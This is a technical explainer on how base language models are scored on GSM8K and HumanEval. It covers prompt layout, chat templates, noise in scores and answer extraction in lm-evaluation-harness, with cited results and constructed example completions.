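# Evaluating base language models on coding and reasoning benchmarks, and why low scores can understate what they can do

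## What a benchmark score of a base model measures

A base language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. In pretraining, developers train it on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, books, papers and code. A shorter phase called mid-training often follows, with a larger share of mathematics, code and worked questions. To turn a base model into an instruction-tuned model, like the chatbots most people know, developers train it further on requests paired with good replies. They usually also use reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs that people or automatic checks prefer. The resulting model follows requests and answers in a conversational form. The people who build and study base models want some idea of how capable a model is before they spend money on tuning it, so they run it on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with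 a fixed way of marking.

Most benchmarks consist of questions, but a base model continues text. Suppose the input is only "How many minutes are there in three days?" On the web, that line may be followed by another worksheet question, four quiz options, or a forum reply saying that this looks like homework. The right answer, 4,320, is one of several plausible continuations, and pretraining does not particularly favor it. In the lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, Lambert gives this as the reason evaluators of base models put solved examples before the question, so that the model has a pattern to continue. Base models also stop differently from instruction-tuned ones. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), Google's pretrained Gemma models finish with an end-of-text marker, while the instruction-tuned ones finish with a marker for the end of a conversational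 turn. A base model that has just written a correct answer may well go on to write the next problem.

The two kinds of model have become less distinct than these definitions suggest. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes adding instruction data and written-out reasoning to mid-training to prepare the model for later tuning. *K2-Horizon* (2026) credits the same practice for a base model that follows instructions about as reliably as fully tuned models do. Such a model may answer a bare question well, but base models from 2021, the year the two tests discussed here date from, mostly would not.

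### GSM8K and HumanEval

Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI published GSM8K in 2021 as a collection of grade-school word problems, each of which takes a few steps of arithmetic. The test set has 1,319 of them. Every problem comes with a reference solution in plain sentences, and the last line holds four hash signs and the final number. An invented item in the same style:

```
Question: A choir hires 3 buses with 24 seats each. On the
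day of the trip 5 seats stay empty. How many people travel?

Reference solution: The buses have 3 * 24 = 72 seats.
With 5 seats empty, 72 - 5 = 67 people travel.
#### 67
```

*Profiling Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) defines the GSM8K score the usual way, as an exact match on the final numerical output. A model therefore gets no credit if it reasons correctly but slips in the last line, and it gets full credit if a wrong argument happens to reach the right number. A program has to find the final number in the model's text before comparing it with the correct answer, and the rule it uses to find that number (the answer extraction) can greatly affect the score.

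HumanEval also dates from 2021. Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI wrote it to test Codex, an early code-writing model. It has 164 problems. Each is the start of a Python function: the line that names the function and its inputs, then a short description, often with an example or two. Again an invented item:

```
def count_longer(words, n):
    """Return how many strings in words have more
    than n characters.
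    >>> count_longer(["fig", "banana", "kiwi"], 3)
    2
    """
```

The model has to write the body of a function. If the function should count the words longer than `n` characters, one line is enough: `return sum(len(w) > n for w in words)`. The evaluator then runs the function against unit tests, small programs that call it with various inputs and check what it returns. A solution has to pass all of them. The usual measure is pass@1, the probability that one attempt succeeds.

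HumanEval's format suits base models fairly well because pretraining on code teaches them to complete half-written functions. In a typical set-up, *Model-Aware Data Selection from In-and-Out Information Interplay* (2026) gives the model each of HumanEval's 164 function stubs unchanged, with no solved examples, but puts five worked problems before each GSM8K question. Those examples show the model, among other things, that a solution should end with four hash signs and a number, a format the question doesn't indicate.

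### Two ways of scoring, and two different floors

Both tests require the model to generate text, but much of the testing of base models compares probabilities instead. A language model assigns a probability to any piece of text, so an evaluator can score a multiple-choice question without having the model write anything. The evaluator computes the probability the model assigns to each answer (the full text, or only the option letter) and counts the most likely one as its choice. Lambert notes that this became the standard for pretraining because models could not always answer in a clean format, and that it involves no sampling, so a rerun should give the same result. One evaluation often uses both methods. In *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026), for example, the score on MMLU, a four-option exam in many school and university subjects, comes from the likelihood of the answer texts, while the GSM8K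 score comes from generating up to 256 tokens and checking for an exact match.

A benchmark's floor, the score a model gets without solving anything, depends on the scoring method. Comparing the probabilities of four options always yields a choice, and a blind choice is right a quarter of the time, so the floor is 25%, commonly called the "chance" level. GSM8K and HumanEval offer no options, and their floor is close to zero because arbitrary numbers will almost never be right and arbitrary code will almost never pass the tests. "Floor" is a better word than "chance" for these two benchmarks because "chance" misleadingly suggests a choice among options.

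*Think Twice* (2026) gives an example of a free-response floor in its results for 16 small open base models, all run with identical prompts and scorers. On the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems, 13 of the 16 score zero and the other three score 3.33%, which is one problem. One of the models that scores zero on the AIME reaches 86.2% on GSM8K, an easier test.

The 25% floor for guessing holds exactly only when every question yields a choice. If the model has to write out its choice, some outputs will contain no readable letter, and a model that guesses blindly will score below 25%. *No Second Run* (2026), which compares seven base models, reports that Kimi-Linear-48B scored 25.2% on GPQA, a four-option test of graduate-level science, and 85.8% on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice test of school science. Both scores came from the same general procedure, in which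 the model generated text and the grader looked for an exact match. The model may have guessed on GPQA, or it may have known a fair number of the answers but lost credit for many of them because the grader found no match in its output.

### What goes into the number

A little algebra makes these possibilities explicit. Call the prompt, the stopping rule and the grader together the pipeline. Then

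measured score = c·r + (1 − c)·f

where c is the share of problems the model solves, r is the share of those solved problems that the pipeline credits, and f is the share of unsolved problems that it credits by mistake. "Solves" needs a convention, and a workable one is that the model, with a suitable prompt, writes a correct solution in one attempt. If r is 1 and f is 0, the score equals c, and this is how most people read a benchmark table.

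Suppose a model can solve half of GSM8K (c = 50%), but the pipeline recognises only one in ten correct solutions (r = 10%) and never credits a wrong one (f = 0). The measured score is 0.5 × 0.1 = 5%. A model that solves only 5% of the problems also scores 5% if the pipeline recognises every correct solution and credits no wrong ones. The score alone can't distinguish these cases, because it gives one equation with three unknowns. Distinguishing them requires measuring r and f separately, mostly by reading outputs.

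On a four-option test, f is about 25% because lucky guesses count. With r = 1, the 25.2% score on GPQA corresponds to a c of nearly zero. Suppose, for illustration, that the grader could find an answer letter in only half of the outputs. Then r falls to 50% and f to 12.5%, and the same score corresponds to a c of about 34%.

Some published scores are hard to explain without a low r. Ettinger and colleagues ran a number of other developers' base models through their own suite, and IBM's Granite 3.3 8B scored 0.0% on HumanEval. It scored 48.5% on MBPP, another set of short Python tasks, and 22.3% on versions of the HumanEval problems in other programming languages. A model that can solve some of these problems in other languages, and about half of a comparable set in Python, surely does not have a c of zero on the originals, so something in the pipeline probably discarded its solutions. Seed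 36B, in the larger size class, is a less extreme case. Among twelve models, it has the best HumanEval score (71.3%) and the worst GSM8K score (26.9%). It also has the highest score of the twelve on the science and mathematics part of MMLU, so a real weakness in school arithmetic, though possible, is a somewhat implausible explanation for its GSM8K score.

Besides format, wrong reference answers also lower r. Some GSM8K problems have them, and a correct solution to such a problem gets no credit. GSM8K-Platinum is a revised test set that corrects or drops the faulty items, and in *Think Twice* every base model with a score on both versions does better on the revised one, by 0.7 to 3.4 points. The term f is usually small on the two free-response tests but not zero, because a poorly designed extraction rule may pick up the right number by accident, and a wrong function may pass an incomplete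 set of unit tests.

### How much of a score is noise

Even a perfect pipeline measures c on a limited number of problems. If one thinks of these as a random draw from all the problems of that type, the standard error of a score p on n problems is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error of a 30% score on HumanEval is √(0.3 × 0.7/164), or about 3.6 percentage points. For a 50% score on GSM8K, it is √(0.5 × 0.5/1,319), or about 1.4 points. Roughly 95% of the time, the measured score falls within two standard errors of the score the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar problems, so a HumanEval score of 30% is compatible with an underlying score anywhere from 23% to 37%. Running several attempts at each problem reduces the noise from sampling the model's output, but not the error from having only 164 problems.

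Scores near zero are easier to read as counts than as percentages. *AutoTrainess* (2026), a study of AI agents that train other models, lists starting scores for four small base models. One of them, Gemma 4B, solves 1 of 164 problems on HumanEval (0.61%) and 81 of 1,319 on GSM8K (6.14%). When a model solves no problems, the standard error formula gives zero, so it can't be used to estimate the uncertainty. A common rule of thumb instead puts the upper 95% limit at 3/n, where n is the number of problems. A score of 0 out of 164 is then compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.8%, and 0 out of 30 AIME problems with a rate of up to 10%.

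The standard error accounts only for chance in which problems are in the test, not for r. In the example above with r = 10%, the model would score 5% on GSM8K with a standard error of 0.6 points. The small standard error would not mean the score accurately measures the model's ability to solve the problems.

### Who still reports these tests, and with what settings

Several developers still publish scores on both tests for their base models. Since June 2026, DeepSeek has done so in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and NVIDIA in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). The group SII, with Xinxu AI, did so in *No Second Run* for its own model, 801-30B. In the table, "8-shot" means the prompt contains eight solved examples, and "zero-shot" means it contains none.

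| Source | Base model | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V4* | V4-Flash | 90.8 (8-shot) | 69.5 (zero-shot) |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | V4-Pro | 92.6 (8-shot) | 76.8 (zero-shot) |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | Ultra | 88.1 (8-shot) | 83.8 (32 samples per problem) |
| *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* | Super | 91.7 (8-shot) | 81.3 (zero-shot, 32 samples) |
| *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* | Lightning | 91.7 (8-shot) | 76.9 (zero-shot, 32 samples) |
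| *No Second Run* | 801-30B | 92.8 (zero-shot) | 78.8 (zero-shot, 4 samples) |

GSM8K used to be run with eight examples in the prompt. *K2-Horizon* follows the newer practice of reporting zero-shot scores, and its flagship base model gets a little over 95%. Zero-shot prompting probably works because mid-training data now contains so many questions with answers.

Scores from different developers are hard to compare, even on the same benchmark. On GSM8K with eight examples, DeepSeek reports 91.1% for its V3.2 base model, while NVIDIA measured 84.4% for the V3.2-Exp base model. The two checkpoints may not be identical, so some of the gap could be real. For Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, the GSM8K scores from NVIDIA and SII agree to within half a point, but on HumanEval NVIDIA reports 76.9% and SII reports 70.0%. Both used the same 164 problems, so the choice of problems cannot explain the seven-point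 gap. The likely causes are differences in sampling, the prompt or how the code was cleaned up.

*GLM-5* (2026) reports that GLM-5-Base scores 68.8% on GSM8K, more than ten points below its predecessor GLM-4.5-Base, but outscores it 87.0% to 78.1% on EvalPlus, a coding benchmark with stricter unit tests. The lower GSM8K score may reflect a real decline in school arithmetic, but it seems at least as likely that the newer model's outputs fit the evaluation pipeline less well.

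Other developers have dropped one or both tests. The Gemma 4 report gives benchmark scores only for the instruction-tuned models. SII therefore ran its own tests on a Gemma 4 base model, found it unusually sensitive to the prompt, and reported the best result over several prompts and scoring methods (68.5% on GSM8K). SII used the default procedure for the other six models in its table, so their scores are not strictly comparable with Gemma's.

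One reason to drop GSM8K is that good base models now get similar scores near the top of its range. Lambert puts the practical ceiling of most benchmarks at 90 to 95%, because of errors in the answer keys. NVIDIA's Super has four times as many parameters as Lightning, yet both score 91.74% on GSM8K. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, Super scores 47.6% and Lightning 29.8%. Harder tests like this have become the usual replacements. *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) reports its base model's scores on LiveCodeBench and MATH, a set of competition problems. *Ministral 3* (2026) reports MATH and MBPP, and the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) reports a 500-problem selection from MATH and a version of MBPP with extra unit tests. These are still free-response tests with a floor near zero, so everything about r also applies to them, and because they are harder,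 a weak base model is more likely to score near that floor.

A few evaluators measure how well a model predicts existing text, in bits per byte or a related unit, instead of scoring generated answers. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) ranks 80 models, many of them base models, by how well they compress text. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that Cursor, which makes a code editor, included text prediction among its measures when it chose a base model for its coding agent. DeepSeek V3.2 predicted Cursor's own code better than Kimi K2.5 did, but Cursor chose Kimi K2.5, citing its generally strong performance and its efficiency on Cursor's infrastructure.

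## Writing the prompt for a base model

GSM8K and HumanEval require a prompt, whereas measuring how well a model predicts existing text does not. A base model's score on these benchmarks depends heavily on the prompt's wording and layout. The prompt works only if its most likely continuation is a solution in the form the grader expects.

The evaluator must decide whether to state the task as an instruction or lay it out like a page from a workbook, whether to show solved examples, whether their solutions should include reasoning, and whether to add chat markers.

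### Instructions, layouts, examples and reasoning

An instruction prompt might look like this:

```
You are an expert in mathematics. Work step by step, then
write the final answer inside \boxed{}.

A baker fills 6 trays with 15 rolls each and sells 72 of
the rolls. How many rolls remain?
```

A base model continues a prompt as if it were the start of a document. Few documents that open with instructions to an expert and a request for a boxed answer go on to give a careful solution. The model may write more questions or more instructions instead, so asking for a box is an unreliable way to get one. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, gave base models multiple-choice questions under two prompts, one of which asked for a boxed answer. Only about 27% of the outputs with a readable answer contained a box.

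A simple prompt puts "Problem:" before the question and "Solution:" after it. Textbooks and worksheets contain many passages in this format, and the text after "Solution:" is nearly always a solution. The prompt should end at the colon, with no trailing space. Most tokenizers attach a space to the word that follows it, so a trailing space produces a token sequence the model rarely saw in training.

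Adding a solved example (the choir problem again) gives a few-shot prompt, here with one shot:

```
Problem: A choir hires 3 buses with 24 seats each. On the
day of the trip 5 seats stay empty. How many people travel?
Solution: The buses have 3 * 24 = 72 seats. With 5 seats
empty, 72 - 5 = 67 people travel.
The final answer is \boxed{67}

Problem: A baker fills 6 trays with 15 rolls each and sells
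72 of the rolls. How many rolls remain?
Solution:
```

The example makes a solution much more likely to come next, and shows how long the solution should be and how it should end. It seems to help in these ways more than by teaching any mathematics. In a test reported in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), examples made from common-sense questions with lettered options helped a good deal on algebra questions that also had lettered options, but much less on arithmetic problems whose answer is a number. Examples also make a base model even more likely to run on into a new problem, because the prompt sets a pattern of one problem after another.

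The example above includes its reasoning, which makes it a chain-of-thought prompt. If its solution were only "67", the model would most likely answer the baker's question with a bare number too, and would have to work out the 18 before writing any digits. When the example shows reasoning, the model first writes 6 * 15 = 90, and the 90 becomes part of the text it uses to predict the next step. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google measured the difference on GSM8K with PaLM, a base model with 540 billion parameters. It solved 18% of the problems when the examples showed only answers, and 57% when they showed the reasoning. A zero-shot prompt can get part of this effect by starting the solution with "Let's think step by step".

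For small models early in training, there is also evidence that including five examples in the prompt works better than including none. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) compared evaluation set-ups on 26 base models with 2 billion parameters each. It judged the set-ups by whether their scores rose during training, were clearly above chance and ranked the models consistently. When set-ups differed only in the number of examples, five examples beat none in 70% of comparisons. The advantage was largest for whether scores rose during training, at 84%. A set-up can meet these criteria without estimating ability correctly, but a score that doesn't respond to further training is probably a poor measure of ability.

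### The BOSE study

*BOSE* ("Base model Oriented Systematic Evaluation"; Luan, Tian and colleagues, 2025) compared instruction with layout, and zero-shot with few-shot, on six base models. The models answered six free-response tests, always writing the most likely next token. CMath and MGSM_zh (translated GSM8K problems) cover school arithmetic in Chinese; Gaokao2023EN, CollegeMath and Minerva Math cover harder mathematics; and Multi_LogiEval covers multi-step logic. The table gives each model's average over the six tests, in percent.

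| Base model | Instruction, zero-shot | Instruction, few-shot | Plain layout, zero-shot | Plain layout, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5 | 12.1 | 15.8 | 36.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 6.5 | 12.9 | 25.6 | 49.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.7 | 22.0 | 13.5 | 44.9 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 7.0 | 23.0 | 23.9 | 52.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.3 | 35.6 | 48.2 | 55.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 58.5 | 36.0 | 46.4 | 60.5 |

Llama-3.1-8B looks nearly incapable of these tasks with a zero-shot instruction, but its average score is eight times as high with the plain layout and examples. Its score rises from 1.6% to 43.6% on MGSM_zh and from zero to 71% on the logic test. The instruction prompt also hides differences between models. The 70B Llama scores only two points above the 8B one with that prompt, but twelve points above it with the best prompt. Between the same two prompts, Qwen2.5-7B gains only 11 points and Qwen2.5-72B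 only two. Both Qwen models score lowest with the instruction plus examples.

The layout with examples gave the highest score in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and test. Seven of the eight exceptions involve Qwen models. On Minerva Math, Qwen2.5-7B scored 23.5% with this layout and 37.9% with the instruction and examples. Qwen2.5-72B scored seven points lower on Minerva Math and six points lower on Gaokao2023EN than with a bare instruction. The layout is therefore a good default, but it isn't always the best prompt for a given model.

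Some of the scores for the zero-shot layout should be treated with caution. Four of the six models score exactly zero on Minerva Math, including the 70B Llama, which gets 47.6% on MGSM_zh with the same prompt. For the other two, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the published Minerva Math score matches the CollegeMath score to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error. If those two scores were also zero, the models' averages for this layout would fall to about 14% and 43%, respectively.

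Luan and colleagues also asked which prompt better predicts how the models rank after instruction tuning. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of models in the same order, −1 if every pair is reversed, and around 0 if the rankings are unrelated. For six Llama models, the τ between base and instruction-tuned scores averaged 0.41 with the zero-shot instruction and 0.78 with the layout and examples. Six models make 15 pairs, so the number of pairs in the same order rose on average from between 10 and 11 to about 13.

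This test is fairly easy because the six models range from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and any measurement that works should at least rank the 70B models above the 1B one. The researchers repeated it on 16 checkpoints of their own small models, which they had also instruction-tuned. The average τ rose from 0.07 to only 0.26, and τ on MGSM_zh fell from 0.05 to −0.15. Among similar models, even scores from the better prompt predicted little about the ranking after tuning.

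The study's other criterion was whether scores rise steadily during pretraining. The average τ between score and training progress across the six free-response tests rose from 0.34 to 0.41 for a 1B model and from 0.46 to 0.54 for a 2B model. These gains are modest next to the jumps in the table, and τ fell for both models on Minerva Math and for the 1B model on MGSM_zh. Perhaps the small models could solve too few problems for any prompt to give a smooth curve.

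### Did all four prompts stop in the same way?

The few-shot layout came with a stopping rule that ends generation as soon as the model writes "Problem:". Luan and colleagues describe this rule only as part of their own method and do not say whether they used it for the other three prompts. It would have made little difference for the instruction with examples, because that prompt separates its examples with blank lines and never contains "Problem:". A model copying that pattern would continue into a new question without triggering the rule.

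Adding examples to the instruction raised Qwen2.5-72B's score from 74.3% to 85.5% on CMath but lowered it from 68.4% to 6.4% on MGSM_zh. Both tests consist of school word problems in Chinese, so the examples probably didn't help the model on one and remove nearly all its ability on the other. More likely, the model solved the problem and then went on to a question of its own, and the MGSM_zh grader read the wrong answer. The CMath grader may have used a different rule. With the examples added, all six models scored between 52% and 86% on CMath but 11% or less on MGSM_zh.

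If so, the gap between 12.1% and 36.9% for Llama-3.1-8B combines the effects of the layout, the stopping rule and how the grader handled extra text, and the published averages can't separate them. The two zero-shot prompts give a somewhat cleaner comparison (4.5% against 15.8%), though the stopping rule may have differed there too. The study's claim that few-shot prompts always outperform zero-shot ones under the same template does not hold for either Qwen model with the instruction, perhaps for the same reason.

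A further check supports a large effect of the prompt itself. The researchers had GPT-4o re-grade the outputs of Llama-3.1-8B on three tests, accepting a correct answer in any format. The scores for the zero-shot instruction rose from 20.6% to 22.7% on CMath, from 1.0% to 4.9% on Gaokao2023EN and from 2.9% to 9.9% on CollegeMath. With the layout and examples, the same grader gave 53.9%, 24.4% and 24.4%. The original grader had missed most of the few correct answers to the instruction prompt on the two harder tests, but even with those counted, the model wrote more than twice as many correct solutions under the better prompt. The researchers did not re-grade the outputs for the instruction with examples, where the stopping rule matters most. Anyone with the stored outputs could settle the matter without running a model again, by cutting each output where a new question begins and re-grading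 it.

### Formatting alone

The BOSE prompts differ in wording and content, but much smaller changes also move scores. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) kept the instruction, the examples and their order fixed, and varied only the formatting, such as capital letters, the separator after a label, the spacing between fields and the numbering of options. They tried ten random formats on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, mainly with the base models LLaMA-2 and Falcon.

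The median gap between the best and worst formats was 7.5 percentage points. On a fifth of the tasks, the gap was at least 15 points in every LLaMA-2 setting, and the largest gap, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points. The gaps persisted with larger models, more examples and instruction tuning.

These figures come from comparing the probabilities of the permitted answers, so a grader's failure to find an answer can't have caused them. The gaps were even larger when the models generated an answer and the researchers checked how it began. However, GSM8K requires a generated solution rather than a class label, so 7.5 points is not an estimate for GSM8K.

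Formats also change which model comes out ahead. In 14% of cases, changing the format reversed the ranking of LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B, with each model leading by at least two points under one of the formats. In about three quarters of those reversals, both leads were statistically significant on 1,000 items. Using the same format for every model therefore doesn't make a comparison fair, since that format may suit one model better. Sclar and colleagues found that how well a format works on one model only weakly predicts how well it works on another.

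Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found even larger effects, but in instruction-tuned models. In *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals*, they changed only the character that separates the examples, and MMLU scores moved by 18 to 29 points for three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their 30 separators included odd ones that few evaluators would choose, so these shifts are closer to a worst case than to a typical error. A line break was among the separators that worked well overall, and it is also what a base model would have seen most often between worked problems.

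### What a chat template does to a base model

A chat template is the fixed wrapping that a developer puts around each message before an instruction-tuned model processes it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a pretrained model has only a few special tokens, such as markers for the beginning and end of a text. The template adds markers for who is speaking and where each turn starts and ends, and all later training uses them. Some templates also add sentences of their own. The Qwen2.5 template, reproduced in *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data* (2024), includes a statement that the model is Qwen, a helpful assistant made by Alibaba Cloud.

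If the pretraining data contained no chat-template markers, the model's internal representations of them have had little or no training, so they are effectively noise around the question. For this reason, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) used a conversation in ordinary words for the Llama-3.1-8B base model. Evaluators commonly give base models a statement to complete and use the chat template only for tuned models, as in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026).

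*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares four ways of prompting two Qwen2.5-Math base models: the bare question, four solved examples, Qwen's own chat template, and DeepSeek's "R1 template". The R1 template describes in plain words a conversation in which an assistant puts its reasoning and its answer in separate tags. The table gives the percentage of MATH-500 problems solved and the average over five mathematics tests.

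| Prompt | 1.5B, MATH-500 | 1.5B, average | 7B, MATH-500 | 7B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 61.8 | 33.1 | 69.0 | 38.2 |
| Four examples | 50.4 | 19.7 | 61.6 | 23.8 |
| Qwen chat template | 33.0 | 24.2 | 50.6 | 26.5 |
| R1 template | 21.2 | 7.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The 7B model solves 69% of MATH-500 from the bare question and none of it with the R1 template. Putting solved examples in the prompt is the usual remedy, but here it also lowers scores. On the 2024 AIME, the 1.5B model solves 5 of 30 problems from the bare question and none after four examples. This may be because the example solutions were shorter than the ones these problems need.

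Training runs by Liu and colleagues fit the view that a template can keep a model from using an ability it still has, though they write that a template can destroy ability. They applied reinforcement learning to the 1.5B model starting from each of the three zero-shot prompts, and with a suitable set of questions all three versions ended near 40% on average. With the Qwen template, training on easy school problems was enough to reach that average, so the model had probably kept the ability and only needed to learn to use it after the template's markers. With the R1 template, the training questions had to be more varied, and some of the gain may have been new learning.

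The R1 template helped other model families. The same researchers gave several base models 500 questions and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each output answered the question or just continued the text, regardless of whether the answer was correct. The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often with the R1 template than without it, whereas the Qwen2.5 models answered every time when given only the question. The template's effect makes sense because a base model continues text, and the natural continuation of a plain-text transcript is the assistant's reply.

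Special markers in the prompt have lowered scores for several models. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports pronounced drops on MATH-500 when Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B were given the official chat template. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports that a chat template lowered accuracy for all six models tested, including Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, when the prompt contained one solved example both with and without the template. Leaving the template out is the sensible default for a base model. If the tokenizer comes with one, a short trial of both versions takes little effort.

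### Why some base models need less help

Qwen2.5 probably answers bare questions because its late pretraining data included many questions with answers. Qwen's developers say they used question-and-answer pairs from chat data to pretrain Qwen2.5-Math, and Liu and colleagues suspect each question and its answer formed one continuous text. A model trained on such text would tend to continue a question with an answer, even with no label in between. As described earlier, Olmo 3 and K2-Horizon have similar data in mid-training. So the BOSE results for Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 may overstate how much help a base model from 2026 needs.

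A rival explanation, at least in part, is that Qwen2.5 may have seen the test problems themselves. Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

Neither explanation means that such a model is robust to prompts in general. Qwen2.5-Math-7B needs no examples or layout, but its score drops to zero with the wrong template. Larger models also seem to be sensitive to the prompt. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) found that the choice of template significantly changed the results of the much larger Qwen2.5-32B base model. SII's trouble with its Gemma 4 base model shows that some recent models still have this problem.

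### Choosing a prompt without inflating the score

If prompts matter this much, an evaluator will want to try several and keep the best. The obvious objection is that picking the winner on the test set inflates the score, because part of the winner's lead is luck. The objection is correct, and the size of the error is easy to estimate. Suppose k prompts are in truth equally good, each measured score has standard error s, and the errors of any two prompts have correlation ρ because they share the same test problems. The best measured score then exceeds the true one, on average, by about

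m·s·√(1 − ρ)

where m is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution, 1.03 for four prompts and 1.54 for ten. For a 30% score on HumanEval, s is 3.6 points. With ten prompts and a correlation of 0.5, the inflation is 1.54 × 3.6 × 0.71, or about 4 points. For a 50% score on GSM8K it is about 1.5 points.

That is enough to reverse a close comparison between two models, but it can't explain a rise from 4.5% to 36.9%. Trying only one prompt would avoid this error but risk a far larger one, understating what the model can do.

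An evaluator can avoid both by choosing the prompt on problems outside the test set. GSM8K has 7,473 training problems, so an evaluator can take the solved examples from some of them and try the candidate prompts on, say, 300 others. The stopping rule and the grader should work equally well for every candidate, or the choice will partly reflect which prompt suits the grader. HumanEval has no training set, but problems from MBPP's training portion are a reasonable substitute if they are rewritten as function stubs to match HumanEval's format.

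Suppose that on 300 held-out problems a base model scores 6% with an instruction, 21% with the plain layout, 44% with four examples added and 46% with eight. The standard error near 50% is about 3 points, so these scores don't show whether four or eight examples work better, but they do rule out the first two prompts. The evaluator chooses eight examples and runs that prompt on the test set, where it scores 45%. The evaluator can then run the other three prompts on the test set too, because the choice has already been made. Even if the four-example prompt scores 46% there, the reported score stays at 45%. The result might read "45% with eight examples, chosen on 300 training problems; range over four prompts 5% to 46%".

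Sclar and colleagues recommend reporting such a range in any case. When comparing several models, evaluators should use the same list of candidate prompts for all of them and choose from it separately for each model.

Instead of choosing one prompt, an evaluator can average the scores from all of them. Qian and colleagues found that several prompts gave a better signal than one, and that it made little difference overall whether they took the maximum or the mean score. The maximum separated models more clearly from chance, but the mean rose more steadily during training, so it is probably the safer choice for tracking a run. The prompt chosen on held-out items is better for testing whether a model can solve the problems at all, because an average that includes a prompt the model can't use will understate what it can do.

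## Scoring GSM8K: stopping the output and extracting the answer

A good prompt makes a base model likely to write a solution, but the evaluation program still has to determine where the solution ends and which number in it is the answer. A mistake in either step can cause a correct solution to be scored as wrong. Many evaluators use lm-evaluation-harness, an open-source program from the research group EleutherAI, for both steps.

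The harness works in a fixed order. The model generates text until it produces an end-of-text marker or a stop string (a piece of text that ends generation), or until it reaches a limit on the number of tokens. Then, as lm-evaluation-harness' *Filters* explains, a filter picks an answer out of the raw text, and a scorer compares it with the reference. Version 3 of the harness's GSM8K task file puts five solved examples in the prompt and uses these settings, along with two special end markers as further stop strings:

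```
stop string        Question:
strict-match       #### (\-?[0-9\.\,]+)           first match
flexible-extract   (-?[$0-9.,]{2,})|(-?[0-9]+)    last match
delete before      ,      \$      (?s).*####      \.$
comparing
```

The patterns are regular expressions, a notation for describing strings. Strict match looks for four hash signs, a space and a number, and takes the first such number in the output. Flexible extract takes the last number in the output, whether or not hash signs precede it. Before comparing the answer with the reference solution, the scorer deletes commas, dollar signs, a final full stop and everything up to and including the hash signs. The last deletion reduces the reference solution to its number. The two strings must then be identical, so "1,200" matches 1200, but "$18.00" becomes "18.00" and does not match 18.

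The deletions happen after extraction, so they don't help strict match with a dollar sign. In "#### $18", the sign stands between the marker and the digits, so the pattern finds nothing. According to *Shared Stopping Decisions Change Answers in HQQ Cache Quantization* (2026), OpenAI's original scoring code can also fail both "Answer: 6" and "#### $6" when the reference is 6. The training library Oumi uses the same pattern as strict match, described in a code comment as one that "also tests the formatting of the model". Flexible extract's pattern accepts any two characters from the permitted set, so if an output trails off in "...", the extracted answer is three dots.

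Both filters run on the same outputs, so a single run produces two GSM8K scores, and a published score is ambiguous without the name of its filter. Even "strict-match" can mean different things. In the harness's chain-of-thought version of GSM8K, which *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* (2026) uses, strict match requires the phrase "The answer is" instead of the hash signs.

### Three completions under both rules

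The three completions below are constructed. They all respond to the question about the baker who fills 6 trays with 15 rolls each and sells 72 rolls, so the right answer is 18. This one is correct but has no marker:

```
The trays hold 6 * 15 = 90 rolls. After the sale,
90 - 72 = 18 rolls remain.
```

This one is correct and has the marker, but runs on into an invented exercise:

```
The trays hold 6 * 15 = 90 rolls. 90 - 72 = 18
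#### 18

Exercise 2. A farmer packs 8 crates with 12 melons each.
How many melons are there?
```

And this one makes a mistake, then runs on into an exercise that happens to have the answer 18:

```
The trays hold 6 * 15 = 80 rolls. 80 - 72 = 8
#### 8

Exercise 2. A bus has 40 seats and 22 passengers. How
many seats are free? 40 - 22 = 18
```

The stop string "Question:" doesn't stop either run-on, because the model calls its new problem an exercise. In the last column, r is again the share of solved problems that the pipeline marks correct, and f is the share of unsolved problems that it marks correct.

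| Completion | Solved? | Strict match | Flexible extract | Effect on the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, no marker | Yes | Nothing found, wrong | 18, right | Strict match lowers r |
| Correct, runs on | Yes | 18, right | 12, wrong | Flexible extract lowers r |
| Mistaken, runs on | No | 8, wrong | 18, right | Flexible extract raises f |

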